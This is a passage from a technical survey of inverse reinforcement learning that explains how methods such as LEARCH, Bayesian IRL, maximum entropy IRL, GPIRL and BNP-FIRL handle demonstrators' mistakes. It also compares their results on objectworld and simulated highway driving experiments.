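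In the first two experiments, they scored a cost function by dividing the cost of the held-out path by the cost of the planned one. This ratio is 1 when the cost function fully explains the person's choice. They didn't use the difference between the two costs because shrinking every cost towards zero would reduce the difference without changing where the robot drives. For the 12-cell path, the ratio stays at 1.2 whatever the cost of the field. The margin objective uses such a difference, so an unachievable demonstration can keep pulling costs down.

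### A corridor around the demonstration

People also draw or drive paths in slightly the wrong place. If a path passes a little too close to trees, the planner's averaging adds part of the trees' cost to the demonstration. The update then lowers the cost of trees, even though the demonstrator was trying to avoid them.

Silver and colleagues dealt with this by requiring only that the best path lie within a corridor of a chosen width around the demonstration. In each round, the planner runs a second time, at the current costs and without the loss, using only cells inside the corridor. LEARCH gives the −1 labels to the resulting path instead of the recorded one. In an example with paths too close to trees, this change tripled LEARCH's average learned cost for the trees.

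A corridor can also fix the uniform-field example if the 10-cell route lies inside it. It doesn't help when a demonstrator passes a lake on the left although the right was shorter, because the better route is across the water, outside the corridor. Such cases still need the normalised update. LEARCH used both corrections on Crusher's overhead maps.

Narrow corridors improved the validation loss on both overhead and onboard data, while wide ones removed the benefit by smoothing away important details. The effect on onboard data was small, with the loss staying between 0.588 and 0.604 for corridor widths of up to about 1.8 metres. Silver and his co-authors chose the width by validation, like the other settings. They compared the robot's plans with the original, unsmoothed held-out paths, so the scores measure how well the robot imitates people, not whether those people chose well.

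The corridor also makes the objective nonconvex. The cost of the demonstration becomes a minimum over many paths, which is concave, so the objective can have several local minima. Suppose a corridor contains both a road and its grass verge. If the early cost function assigns the verge a lower cost, the second planner run follows the verge. LEARCH then lowers the verge's cost further, even if the demonstrator drove on the road. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration can lead to a poor cost function in this way. They report that all the local minima they found with more than a few demonstrations were satisfactory, presumably because another demonstrated path usually resolves the ambiguity left by one corridor.

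They also suggest varying the corridor's width along the path, so that it is narrow where precision matters, or using two separate corridors when the expert considers two routes equally good. Either would give the learner information about how exact the demonstration is, but someone would have to supply that information.

### Mistakes that remain

Neither correction is designed for the driver who turns back at a dead end, so Silver and colleagues added a filter. They first fit a cost function to a single drive, using more complex regressors than they plan to use in the end. They then discard the moments with unusually large slack for that drive. If even an overly flexible cost function can't fit what the driver did at some moment, the problem is probably in the recording. In one test, the filter removed about 10 per cent of a drive. The fit to the other 90 per cent improved, as expected,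 and the validation loss improved slightly.

The filter has the opposite weakness to the one at the junction. With a flexible cost function, the rain can explain the two wrong turns, so they have little or no slack and the filter keeps them. It can find only mistakes that the features cannot explain.

A driver who chooses the wrong route is harder still to handle. Suppose someone fails to notice a road and drives through 12 cells of scrub, when the road would have taken 10. The two routes cross different terrain, so the normalised update raises the cost of road and lowers the cost of scrub. The filter doesn't flag the demonstration, because the road lies outside the corridor and a low enough cost for scrub would explain the drive perfectly. LEARCH then depends on other demonstrations, in which drivers did take the road, to outweigh this one. If some combination of features distinguishes this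 stretch of scrub from other scrub, those demonstrations may not outweigh it, and the robot will then learn to prefer scrub wherever that combination occurs.

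## How do probabilistic methods allow for mistakes?

In a margin objective, a mistake has the same effect as a missing feature, because both can make the demonstration score worse than some alternative. Probabilistic methods add a model of how mistakes arise. The model gives every action some probability, including bad ones, and the algorithm searches for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour probable.

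The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks actions at random but picks better ones more often:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and β sets how closely the demonstrator's choices follow these values. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the choices approach the optimal ones that FIRL requires. The formula comes from physics, where 1/β corresponds to temperature.

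A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator choosing between two actions picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βg)), where g is the gap in value between them. At β = 1, this probability is 48 per cent for a gap of 0.1 but only 0.7 per cent for a gap of 5. For example, a driver who follows this model often takes the slightly longer of two routes but hardly ever drives off the road.

### What eight out of ten reveals

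The demonstrator at the junction took route A eight times and route B twice. If p is the probability of choosing A, this record has probability p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.8. With β = 1, p equals 1/(1 + exp(−g)), so the best-fitting gap g is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Choices of A and B | Gap under the margin objective | Gap for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
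| 5 and 5 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 99 and 1 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 or more | no finite best value |

Under the probabilistic model, the error rate measures how much the demonstrator cares about the choice. Raising the gap g changes the log-probability of the 8–2 record at a rate of 8 − 10p, which is the number of times the demonstrator took A minus the number the model predicts. A larger gap therefore makes the record more probable until the predicted error rate matches the observed one. Under the margin objective, correct choices no longer favor a larger gap once it reaches 1.

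Ten choices are still weak evidence. The 8–2 record is about seven times as probable with a gap of 1.39 as with no preference, but the 6–4 record is only 1.2 times as probable with the gap that fits it best as with no preference.

The data also determine only the product βg, so a careless driver with strong preferences looks the same as a careful driver with weak ones. With β = 2, the 8–2 split implies a gap of 0.69. The ratio between two gaps doesn't depend on β, provided that β is the same for both. If one person splits 8–2 at one junction and 6–4 at another, the first gap is 3.4 times the second.

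The bottom row of the table shows that if the demonstrator never errs, a larger gap always fits better. This is a weakness because the method then needs something else to limit the size of the reward.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply that limit with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the demonstrations D:

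P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R), with P(D | R) ∝ exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ))

Their α is the β above, and they describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Q* is the value of an action if the demonstrator behaves optimally afterward, so the model treats each mistake as isolated.

The designer can use the prior to encode existing beliefs about the reward. A Laplace prior suits tasks where most states have a reward near zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range suits planning tasks with a few valuable goals. Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case, because it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and completely known.

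Many reward functions usually remain plausible, and the method keeps all of them, weighted by probability. A sampling algorithm moves at random between neighbouring reward functions and spends more time at the probable ones. The average of the samples estimates the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for this mean reward has the smallest expected loss, given the remaining uncertainty, so the method doesn't have to single out one of the plausible rewards.

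Their formula has a technical flaw, because the factor that the "∝" in P(D | R) leaves out depends on the reward, but their analysis of the sampler treats it as a constant. Without that factor, the score at the junction is 8Q*(A) + 2Q*(B), which rises when either route becomes more valuable, even the one chosen by mistake. Choi and Kim later wrote out the full denominator, which removes the problem.

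The approach allows the expert to make mistakes, but it assumes that the expert is trying to maximise the reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time. An expert who is still exploring breaks the first assumption. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir used one demonstrator that had not quite finished learning and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's. Neither demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, so the method can be useful even when its model of the demonstrator is somewhat wrong.

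### Maximum entropy over paths

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential rule to whole paths. They argued that maximum margin planning, which their co-author Bagnell had helped develop two years earlier, has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstration clearly better than every alternative. They thought this was common because people are imperfect and planners capture only part of the situation.

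On a map without chance events, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths. The formula follows from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature expectations. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's totals, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows. For the demonstrator who drives fast half the time, if "fast" is the only feature, the maximum entropy solution tosses a new coin at every step instead of one coin for the whole drive.

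Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights by following the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected totals under the model. The update in maximum margin planning has almost the same form, but it compares the demonstration with the single optimal loss-augmented path instead of an average over all paths.

Averaging solves the problem of the uniform field, where a demonstrator crossed 12 cells when 10 would have been enough. Suppose the only options are one 10-cell path and one 12-cell path, and each cell costs c. The longer path is then exp(2c) times less likely than the shorter one. If the demonstrator takes the longer path once in 101 crossings, the best fit has exp(2c) = 100, so c is about 2.3. The hundred 10-cell crossings therefore keep the cost well above zero, which they could not do under LEARCH's ordinary update.

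### The soft Bellman backup

A real map has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from later states to earlier ones. In the form that Levine and colleagues use, the equations are:

- Q(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)]
- V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over all actions a
- P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Ordinary planning uses the same first line but sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). The second line replaces that maximum with a "soft" version, which is at least as large as the true maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

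An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how this differs from the model in Bayesian IRL. Three routes lead to a goal, each with a total reward of 0. Two of them share their first stretch and then fork, and the third is separate from the start. The soft value at the fork is log(e⁰ + e⁰) = log 2, so the first step towards the fork has a value of log 2 and the first step on the separate route has a value of 0. These steps have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so each complete route has a probability of 1/3. Bayesian IRL uses Q*, which gives both first steps a value of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/2, so each forked route has a probability of only 1/4.

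Ziebart and colleagues see the second result as a defect because routes with equal reward can get different probabilities, and the best policy may not be the most probable. But counting paths also has an odd effect. If a mapmaker draws one of two equally good roads as two parallel tracks, the probability of taking that road rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though nothing has changed for the driver.

The 2008 algorithm also handles chance events only approximately. It averages exp(V) over the next states, whereas the equations above average V itself. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. Ignoring discounting, the soft backup gives this action a value of 1, while the 2008 algorithm gives it about 1.43. The 2008 algorithm therefore overvalues actions with uncertain outcomes. The two methods agree when every action has a certain outcome, as on a road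 map.

Ziebart and colleagues first applied their model to road maps, training it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and testing it on 7,403 held-out trips. Its predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3 per cent for an action-level model like the one in Bayesian IRL and 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning. A rule that always chose the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent. The three learned models used the same 22 linear features, so the gap between them comes from how they model the driver. The gap is modest, although the researchers had already discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

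### GPIRL: a nonlinear reward without a list of constructed features

Both of these methods tolerate mistakes, but neither builds new features. Levine and colleagues introduced GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning) in the same 2011 paper in which they criticised the margin methods. GPIRL combines the soft Bellman likelihood with a nonlinear reward, and to their knowledge it was the first method to do so.

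A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its central part is a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points should agree. GPIRL computes this from the atomic features x and x′ of two states:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

The constant v sets the overall size of the rewards, and each λₖ sets the relevance of one feature. If "left lane" has a relevance of 0.01, two states that differ only in lane have a correlation of 0.995, so their rewards are almost certain to be nearly equal. If "police near" has a relevance of 6, two states that differ only in whether police are near have a correlation of 0.05, so their rewards can be quite different.

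If "fast" and "police near" have high relevance and the other features have almost none, GPIRL can give each of the four situations in the police example its own reward. It can therefore represent the effect of "fast and police near" without constructing the conjunction. GPIRL also selects features, because it learns the relevance weights from the demonstrations.

#### Inducing points

In its ordinary use, a Gaussian process fits a curve to measured outputs. Nobody measures rewards in IRL, so GPIRL treats them as unknowns. It chooses a set of points in feature space, called inducing points, and learns a reward for each. If u is the list of these rewards, the rewards r at all other states follow from

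r = Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

where Kᵤᵤ holds the kernel values between pairs of inducing points and Kᵣᵤ those between the other states and the inducing points. In effect, each state's reward is a weighted combination of the rewards at similar points. The same formula gives rewards for a new road.

Inverting Kᵤᵤ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. On a 32 by 32 grid, using 128 inducing points instead of all 1,024 states makes the inversion about 512 times faster. Levine and colleagues used every state on the demonstrated paths and added random states until they had enough. Too few points, or badly placed ones, may miss a region where the reward changes.

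#### The combined likelihood

GPIRL looks for the rewards u and the kernel settings θ (the relevance weights and v) that maximise the sum of two terms:

log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ)

The first is the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, which is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the recorded steps. The second is

−½ uᵀKᵤᵤ⁻¹u − ½ log|Kᵤᵤ| + log P(θ) + a constant

and it keeps the reward simple. Its first part penalises different rewards at points that the kernel treats as similar. With v = 1, rewards of +1 and −1 at two points cost 10 units of log-probability if the points have a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.1 if the correlation is 0.1. The second part favours kernels that treat many points as similar, which means kernels with few relevant features.

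This objective trades off allowing a mistake against making the reward more complicated. An action that contradicts the current reward lowers the first term by a finite amount. Changing the reward to explain the action may lower the second term by more, in which case GPIRL treats the action as a mistake. FIRL cannot do this because its conditions are strict.

On its own, the second term has a degenerate solution, because −½ log|Kᵤᵤ| can grow without limit if all the relevance weights and rewards shrink towards zero, whatever the demonstrator did. Levine and colleagues therefore added a prior that penalises inducing points whose rewards determine one another too closely. A separate penalty, Σ log(λₖ + 1), pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. An exact calculation would average over every reward function compatible with u, but GPIRL approximates this by using only the central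 one, given by the formula for r.

#### Local optima

Unlike linear maximum margin planning, GPIRL does not guarantee a single optimum. When the algorithm learns the kernel settings together with the rewards, the likelihood can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor one. For instance, if the algorithm gives weight to lanes early on, it could settle on a lane-based reward that no small change would improve.

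The problem gets worse with a second kernel, which Levine and colleagues designed for sharp thresholds such as "within two car-lengths of a police vehicle". This kernel passes each feature through an S-shaped curve, so the reward can change quickly near the middle of the curve and hardly at all elsewhere. As the curve becomes steeper, the gradient for its position vanishes, so the search can't correct a misplaced threshold. Levine and colleagues restarted the search from a few random settings to deal with this.

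Lee, Choi and Oh later extended Gaussian-process IRL to demonstrations of what *not* to do. Ordinary demonstrations contain little information about low-reward regions, because competent people avoid them. The extended model uses a "proficiency" parameter to account for both good and deliberately bad examples.

### Good turns on a bad route

Random choices do not cover every kind of mistake. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, criticized maximum entropy IRL for assuming that demonstrations are globally optimal or nearly so, much as Levine and colleagues had criticized margin methods. Their counterexample is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. The driver who missed the road and crossed the scrub made this kind of mistake, perhaps while steering very well. If the road was much better, a maximum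 entropy model makes the whole drive very improbable, and raising the drive's probability means making scrub more attractive.

Levine and Koltun compare each demonstration only with small variations on the same path. They approximate the total reward near the path by a quadratic function, with slope g and curvature H, and maximise

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H|

The first term is largest when the slope is zero, meaning that no small adjustment would improve the path. The second is larger for rewards that place the path on a sharp peak, where small departures lose a lot of reward. This is similar to a margin, although it compares the path only with nearby ones. The reward can be linear or a Gaussian process like GPIRL's.

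In a simulated navigation task, they generated demonstrations by improving random paths until no small change helped. Both versions of their method approached the correct behaviour as the number of examples grew, but maximum entropy IRL did not, even with 64 examples. When the demonstrator did choose the best route, the method loses information because it does not use what that choice reveals about the alternatives. It also requires smooth features and actions with deterministic outcomes.

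### BNP-FIRL: a prior over conjunctions

GPIRL's reward is hard to read because it is a formula over inducing points. In 2013, Choi and Kim proposed BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric feature construction for IRL), which keeps FIRL's logical conjunctions but replaces its strict conditions with the softmax likelihood from Bayesian IRL. Its reward is a weighted sum of these conjunctions.

The prior has to cover an unknown number of conjunctions of unknown length. Choi and Kim build it from three random choices:

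- Each atomic feature is either available or switched off everywhere, with a prior that favours few available features.
- An "Indian buffet process" decides which features belong to which conjunctions.
- A fair coin toss decides whether a feature appears as itself or negated.

The second step is named after a story about diners choosing dishes from an endless buffet. Here, the diners are atomic features and the dishes are conjunctions. Each feature in turn tends to join conjunctions that many earlier features have joined, and the m-th feature also starts α/m new ones on average. With α = 1 and 31 atomic features, this gives about four conjunctions on average, although the data can support more.

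The algorithm then samples from the posterior, as in Bayesian IRL. It repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding a feature to a conjunction, negating it or altering a weight, and tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable without making the feature set too unlikely. Choi and Kim average the samples to get the reward, and use the most probable sample to get a readable list of features.

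The four features it found in objectworld show how readable the result can be. Being close to both relevant colours has a weight of 8.61, and being close to the first but not the second has −11.53. The third feature adds −7.29 to that penalty within nine cells of an irrelevant colour, and the last gives 0.51 to states further away from the irrelevant colour. If most of the grid lies within nine cells of the irrelevant colour, the usual penalty is −18.82, roughly twice the size of the bonus, which is consistent with the true rewards of +1 and −2. However, the learned reward also depends on an irrelevant colour.

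#### How a prior guards against coincidences

In the rain example, the demonstrator took B on exactly the two rainy visits. Under the best constant gap, the ten choices have a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. A reward that is higher for A in dry weather and higher for B in the rain can bring this probability close to 1, which is up to 149 times higher. Choosing a reward by likelihood alone would therefore still select the wrong explanation.

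A prior penalises each such explanation according to how many others the algorithm could have tried. In the rain example, about 12 of the 1,860 two-feature conjunctions fit the mistakes by chance. A simpler prior than Choi and Kim's could assign a 50 per cent chance that no conjunction matters and divide the rest equally among the 1,860. If the gap is 2 in both kinds of weather, a coincidental conjunction fits about 42 times better than the constant gap. All 12 together then have about a quarter of the posterior weight of the constant gap. With unlimited gaps, their combined weight would nearly equal that of the constant gap.

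This prior gives less protection against mistakes as evidence accumulates. If the demonstrator kept taking B by mistake whenever it rained, a few more visits would outweigh the prior.

Choi and Kim write that they assume the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, even though their likelihood allows mistakes. As with MMPBoost, the algorithm requires a weaker assumption than the paper makes.

### Neural networks

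Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network compute the reward from the features. Training needs only one change to maximum entropy IRL. For each state, the algorithm calculates

(visits by the demonstrator) − (visits that the model expects)

and standard backpropagation then adjusts the network to raise the reward where this number is positive and lower it where it is negative. LEARCH sends almost the same signal to its regressors, with the visits of one loss-augmented path in place of the expected visits. The network builds its own features in its inner layers, so there is no separate construction step.

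Wulfmeier and colleagues mainly wanted a method that scales. GPIRL needs more inducing points as the reward becomes more complicated, and each point adds to the time it takes to evaluate a state. With a network of fixed size, that time doesn't depend on the number of training demonstrations.

They also tested a reward that is hard to represent with conjunctions. In their Binaryworld, every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a state's reward depends on the number of blue cells in the 3 by 3 block around it: positive for exactly four, negative for exactly five and zero otherwise. Little can be inferred about the reward from the colour of any one cell. They count 512 conjunctions, one for each colouring of the block, although 252 would be enough because the other colourings have a reward of zero. GPIRL's kernel also handles this reward poorly, because blocks with four and five blue cells can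 differ in a single cell yet have opposite rewards. The network learned the rule from demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random, and it clearly outperformed GPIRL, BNP-FIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL.

On objectworld, where the reward is simpler, the network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach the same level, and it was slightly more prone to overfitting when there were many irrelevant colours. In another test, the network received only the positions of the objects and learned to compute what it needed from the surrounding cells. This required still more data, but the designer no longer had to supply distance features, as all earlier methods based on conjunctions had required.

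### Choosing features from the frequency of behaviour

Researchers have recently returned to short, readable rewards. Baimukashev and colleagues choose polynomial features by how well they predict a path's probability, and they justify this with the maximum entropy model. The logarithm of the path formula is log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − log Z. If the reward is linear in the right features, the log-probability of a path is linear in its feature totals. The algorithm can therefore select features before it learns a reward.

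On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the selected features led to an average score of 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for all the candidate features together and 93 for hand-picked ones. On a two-link swinging arm, using all the candidates worked slightly better than selecting some. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* extends the method to simulated walking robots. Its rewards have 10 to 20 weights, while the neural networks of rival methods have 609 parameters. On a two-legged walker, the extended method scored 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features and 4,242 for the demonstrator.

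This way of selecting features depends heavily on the Boltzmann assumption, because it treats common behaviour as good behaviour. If demonstrators often made the same mistake, the features associated with it would look important. A path can also be rare just because it began in an unusual place, and in both papers the starting states were random. The demonstrators were well-trained programs, so these results are little evidence of how well the selection works when people make mistakes.

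### Building features without a margin

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct features without a margin or a Boltzmann model of mistakes. The method first fits a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations by ordinary imitation. It then constructs reward features under which the policy gradient is zero, so no small change in the parameters would improve the expected reward to first order. Finally, it looks for a combination of these features under which departures from the fitted policy reduce the expected reward as much as possible. Metelli and colleagues call this criterion "similar in spirit" to the margin methods.

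They argue that the usual distinction between optimal and suboptimal experts does not apply, because the algorithm creates a space of rewards that includes some under which the fitted policy is optimal. But this builds in the assumption that the fitted policy is optimal. Because the assumption applies to that policy rather than to each recorded action, its effect depends on how the policy handles mistakes in the recorded actions.

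Suppose the policy at the junction has a single parameter p, the probability of taking A, which imitation sets to 0.8. The expected reward is p·R(A) + (1 − p)·R(B), and its slope in p is R(A) − R(B). The slope is zero only if R(A) = R(B), so the method infers that the two routes are equally good, whereas a Boltzmann model infers a reward gap of 1.39. The same happens in a larger problem if the policy has separate parameters for every state and gives every action some probability.

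The method avoids this collapse when the policy has few parameters, so that one parameter has to fit many states, or when the designer fixes the amount of random behaviour in advance. Metelli and colleagues did both in a simulated taxi task, where the policy depended on a few features of the state and a fixed share of its actions, either zero or 10 per cent, was random. In both cases, a new policy learned faster from the constructed reward than from the true one.

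## How much do noisy and human demonstrations hurt in experiments?

In their 2011 paper criticising margin methods, Levine and colleagues also tested these methods on demonstrations that contained mistakes. GPIRL beat every margin method in the comparison, but it is hard to tell whether the mistakes caused this, because the tasks were also difficult for other reasons.

### Expected value difference

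The main score in these experiments is the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

EVD = V(π*) − V(π̂)

Here π* is the optimal policy for the true reward and π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. Both values V use the true reward, so the experimenter must know that reward to compute the score.

In the police example, suppose police are near half the time and γ = 0.9. The careful driver's value is then 5. A linear reward that favours speed makes the car go fast at every step, which earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, for a value of 0. The expected value difference is therefore 5. Multiplying the learned reward by ten would not change this difference, because the policy would be the same. Doubling the true reward would double the difference, so expected value differences are not comparable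 across tasks.

A score of zero means the learned policy is as good as the optimal one on that map. The learned reward may still depend on the wrong features, so the experiments also include transfer tests, which apply the reward to new maps.

GPIRL models a demonstrator who acts partly at random, but Levine and colleagues scored the best deterministic policy for each learned reward. They thought scoring random policies would be unfair to margin methods, which have no model of randomness.

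### Objectworld

Objectworld is a grid of randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of sending it in a different random direction. These slips are part of the environment, not mistakes by the demonstrator, because the recordings contain the action the demonstrator chose.

The true reward depends on two outer colours. It is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of the first colour and within 2 cells of the second, negative in other cells within 3 cells of the first, and zero everywhere else. As in the police example, the second colour matters only near the first. A linear function of those two distance tests cannot represent this reward.

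All the other colours are distractors. Each yes-or-no feature records whether the nearest object of a particular inner or outer colour is within a set number of cells, from 1 up to the width of the grid. A 32 by 32 grid with two colours has 128 such features, and one with twelve colours has 768. The reward depends on only two of them. A second version of the task supplies the distances themselves.

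Levine and colleagues gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 demonstrations of 8 steps each. They drew the actions from the maximum entropy model. They repeated each test on eight random maps and, according to the paper, tried each learned reward on four more. (The poster by Levine and colleagues gives ten new maps for objectworld.)

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's reward consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL still did well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL. A prior that favours sparse weights helped maximum entropy IRL, but its reward was still linear. FIRL needs yes-or-no features, so it was not included in the tests with raw distances.

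### MMPBoost and LEARCH

The same experiments included MMPBoost, LEARCH, linear maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's projection method. Levine and colleagues put the scores for these four methods in supplementary tables because GPIRL, FIRL and maximum entropy IRL "consistently produced better results".

This ranking does not fit the criticism very well. FIRL has the strictest conditions of these methods and no slack, while MMPBoost and LEARCH can leave a mistake unexplained for a penalty. If not allowing for mistakes had been the main problem, FIRL should have done worse than the other two.

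Irrelevant features are a more likely reason for MMPBoost's poor results. Levine and colleagues had already blamed such features for MMPBoost's failure on the 2010 highway task, where the demonstrators were optimal, and objectworld also has many of them. LEARCH was also outside its usual setting, because it was built to plan a route to a goal and objectworld has no goal.

### A reward that fits the mistakes

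Levine and colleagues wrote that FIRL's weaker performance was "likely due to the suboptimal expert examples". As evidence, they show the reward each method learned on part of a map. GPIRL's reward matches the true one. FIRL's is a patchwork, which they describe as an "overly complex reward" that would make the flawed demonstrator optimal.

FIRL has to account for a mistaken step by adding splits to its tree, as in the example of the unnoticed police car. With 128 distance tests available, one will often fit the mistake, such as whether an object with an irrelevant inner colour is within 7 cells. The new leaf covers every cell with the same test results, including cells on new maps, so one mistaken step can become a general preference.

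Mistakes that barely reduce the demonstrator's total reward may cause much of this trouble. The maximum entropy demonstrator acts most randomly where all the options have similar value, such as in an area far from any relevant object. If all five actions are equally good there, GPIRL's model gives each one a probability of 20 per cent, so a random walk through the area has little effect on the reward it learns. FIRL has to make every step of that walk better than the alternatives, by the same margin as a step towards a large reward.

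This is a convincing account of how noise could harm FIRL. But one picture cannot show how much of FIRL's loss comes from noise, and the 2011 experiments included no run of FIRL with optimal demonstrations.

### Noise that matched GPIRL's model

The synthetic demonstrations also gave GPIRL an advantage, because the formula that generated the mistakes was the same one GPIRL uses to interpret them. Its model of the demonstrator was therefore exactly right. Maximum entropy IRL had the same advantage but could represent only linear rewards. FIRL, which could represent the right reward, had no model of mistakes.

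The objectworld results therefore show that GPIRL works well when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence of how it performs when a demonstrator's mistakes follow another pattern, as real people's mistakes may well do.

### People at the wheel

The human tests partly address this objection, because the drivers' actions did not come from a formula. The drivers used the simulated highway from the police example, which was 64 car-lengths long in the synthetic tests, and tried to follow the rule about speeding near police. Levine and colleagues gave the algorithms 2 to 16 of these human demonstrations, compared with 2 to 64 demonstrations of 32 steps in the synthetic tests.

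GPIRL again learned a more accurate reward than maximum entropy IRL or FIRL. A map of the rewards for driving at top speed shows that GPIRL learned to penalise speeding near police, a relationship the other two methods did not capture accurately. The "true" reward in this test encodes the rule the driver was trying to follow, so any departure from the rule counts as a mistake.

GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that GPIRL's model of mistakes is "a reasonable reflection of actual human suboptimality". The inference is weak, because GPIRL could also score similarly if both sets of mistakes were too mild to affect its results, whatever their pattern. A direct test would compare how often people chose each action with how often the model predicts they would.

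The scores from the human and synthetic tests also may not be directly comparable. According to the poster by Levine and colleagues, the human tests measured the value difference against the random maximum entropy policy for the true reward. The paper's definition suggests that the synthetic tests used the optimal policy instead. The maximum entropy policy collects less reward than the optimal one, so the same learned reward gets a lower score when measured against it.

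Levine and colleagues include an optimal drive in the supplementary video only for reference and did not give it to the algorithms. Like the objectworld tests, the 2011 highway tests therefore do not show how well FIRL would have done with optimal demonstrations.

### FIRL with a perfect demonstrator

Choi and Kim filled much of this gap in 2013, when they compared BNP-FIRL with FIRL and GPIRL on objectworld. They ran every test with two demonstrators, one optimal and one that took a random action 20 per cent of the time. They used 10 random training maps, 10 new maps per training map, and 20-step demonstrations. One set of tests varied the number of demonstrations with four colours, and another varied the number of colours with 50 demonstrations.

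With the optimal demonstrator, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL performed about equally well. FIRL, which had 21 features to BNP-FIRL's four, did worse than BNP-FIRL. On the highway task, also with optimal driving, GPIRL did slightly better than BNP-FIRL, and FIRL did worse than both. FIRL can therefore do worse than these methods even when the demonstrations contain no mistakes.

The main explanation that Choi and Kim give, FIRL's limit of one constructed feature per state, would apply equally to the 2011 results.

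FIRL's margin may be another cause of its extra features. Even an optimal demonstrator often chooses between actions that are almost equally good. In an empty part of the grid, for example, going up and then right may be almost as good as going right and then up. If the better choice is better by only 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the true reward fails FIRL's condition unless all the rewards are ten times larger. Instead of scaling up the rewards, the optimisation step may add small local bonuses along the demonstrated path, which the tree then has to fit. Neither paper tests how many of the extra features come from such near-ties.

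### When the noise follows another pattern

The demonstrator that takes random actions 20 per cent of the time makes a different kind of mistake from the demonstrator in the 2011 tests. If each random action is equally likely to be any of the five, it is right one time in five, so about 16 per cent of all actions are wrong, or 3.2 in an average demonstration of 20 steps.

Each of these mistakes has a 4 per cent chance of occurring at every step, no matter how serious it is. Under a Boltzmann model, by contrast, serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones.

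Neither GPIRL nor BNP-FIRL assumes mistakes of this kind. On these demonstrations, BNP-FIRL outperformed both GPIRL and FIRL, although it had matched GPIRL on the optimal ones. Choi and Kim conjecture that their likelihood is particularly robust to noise, but they did not test this separately, for example by giving GPIRL the same likelihood. Still, the result suggests that GPIRL's strong performance in 2011 depended partly on noise that suited it.

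The most useful comparison would be between FIRL's scores with the two demonstrators. In their discussion, Choi and Kim rank the methods under each demonstrator but do not calculate how much worse each method did when the mistakes were added.

### A rerun with a different ranking

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh later reran several of these methods on 32 by 32 objectworlds with two colours. The table gives the average expected value differences over eight runs.

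| Method | Form of the reward | 10 demonstrations | 80 demonstrations | 640 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL | Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BNP-FIRL | weighted conjunctions | 10.76 | 9.74 | 10.27 |
| Bayesian IRL | not specified | 14.72 | 13.26 | 12.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | linear | 18.33 | 14.29 | 13.70 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | linear | 33.72 | 32.61 | 32.63 |
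| Abbeel and Ng | linear | 32.20 | 31.63 | 33.18 |

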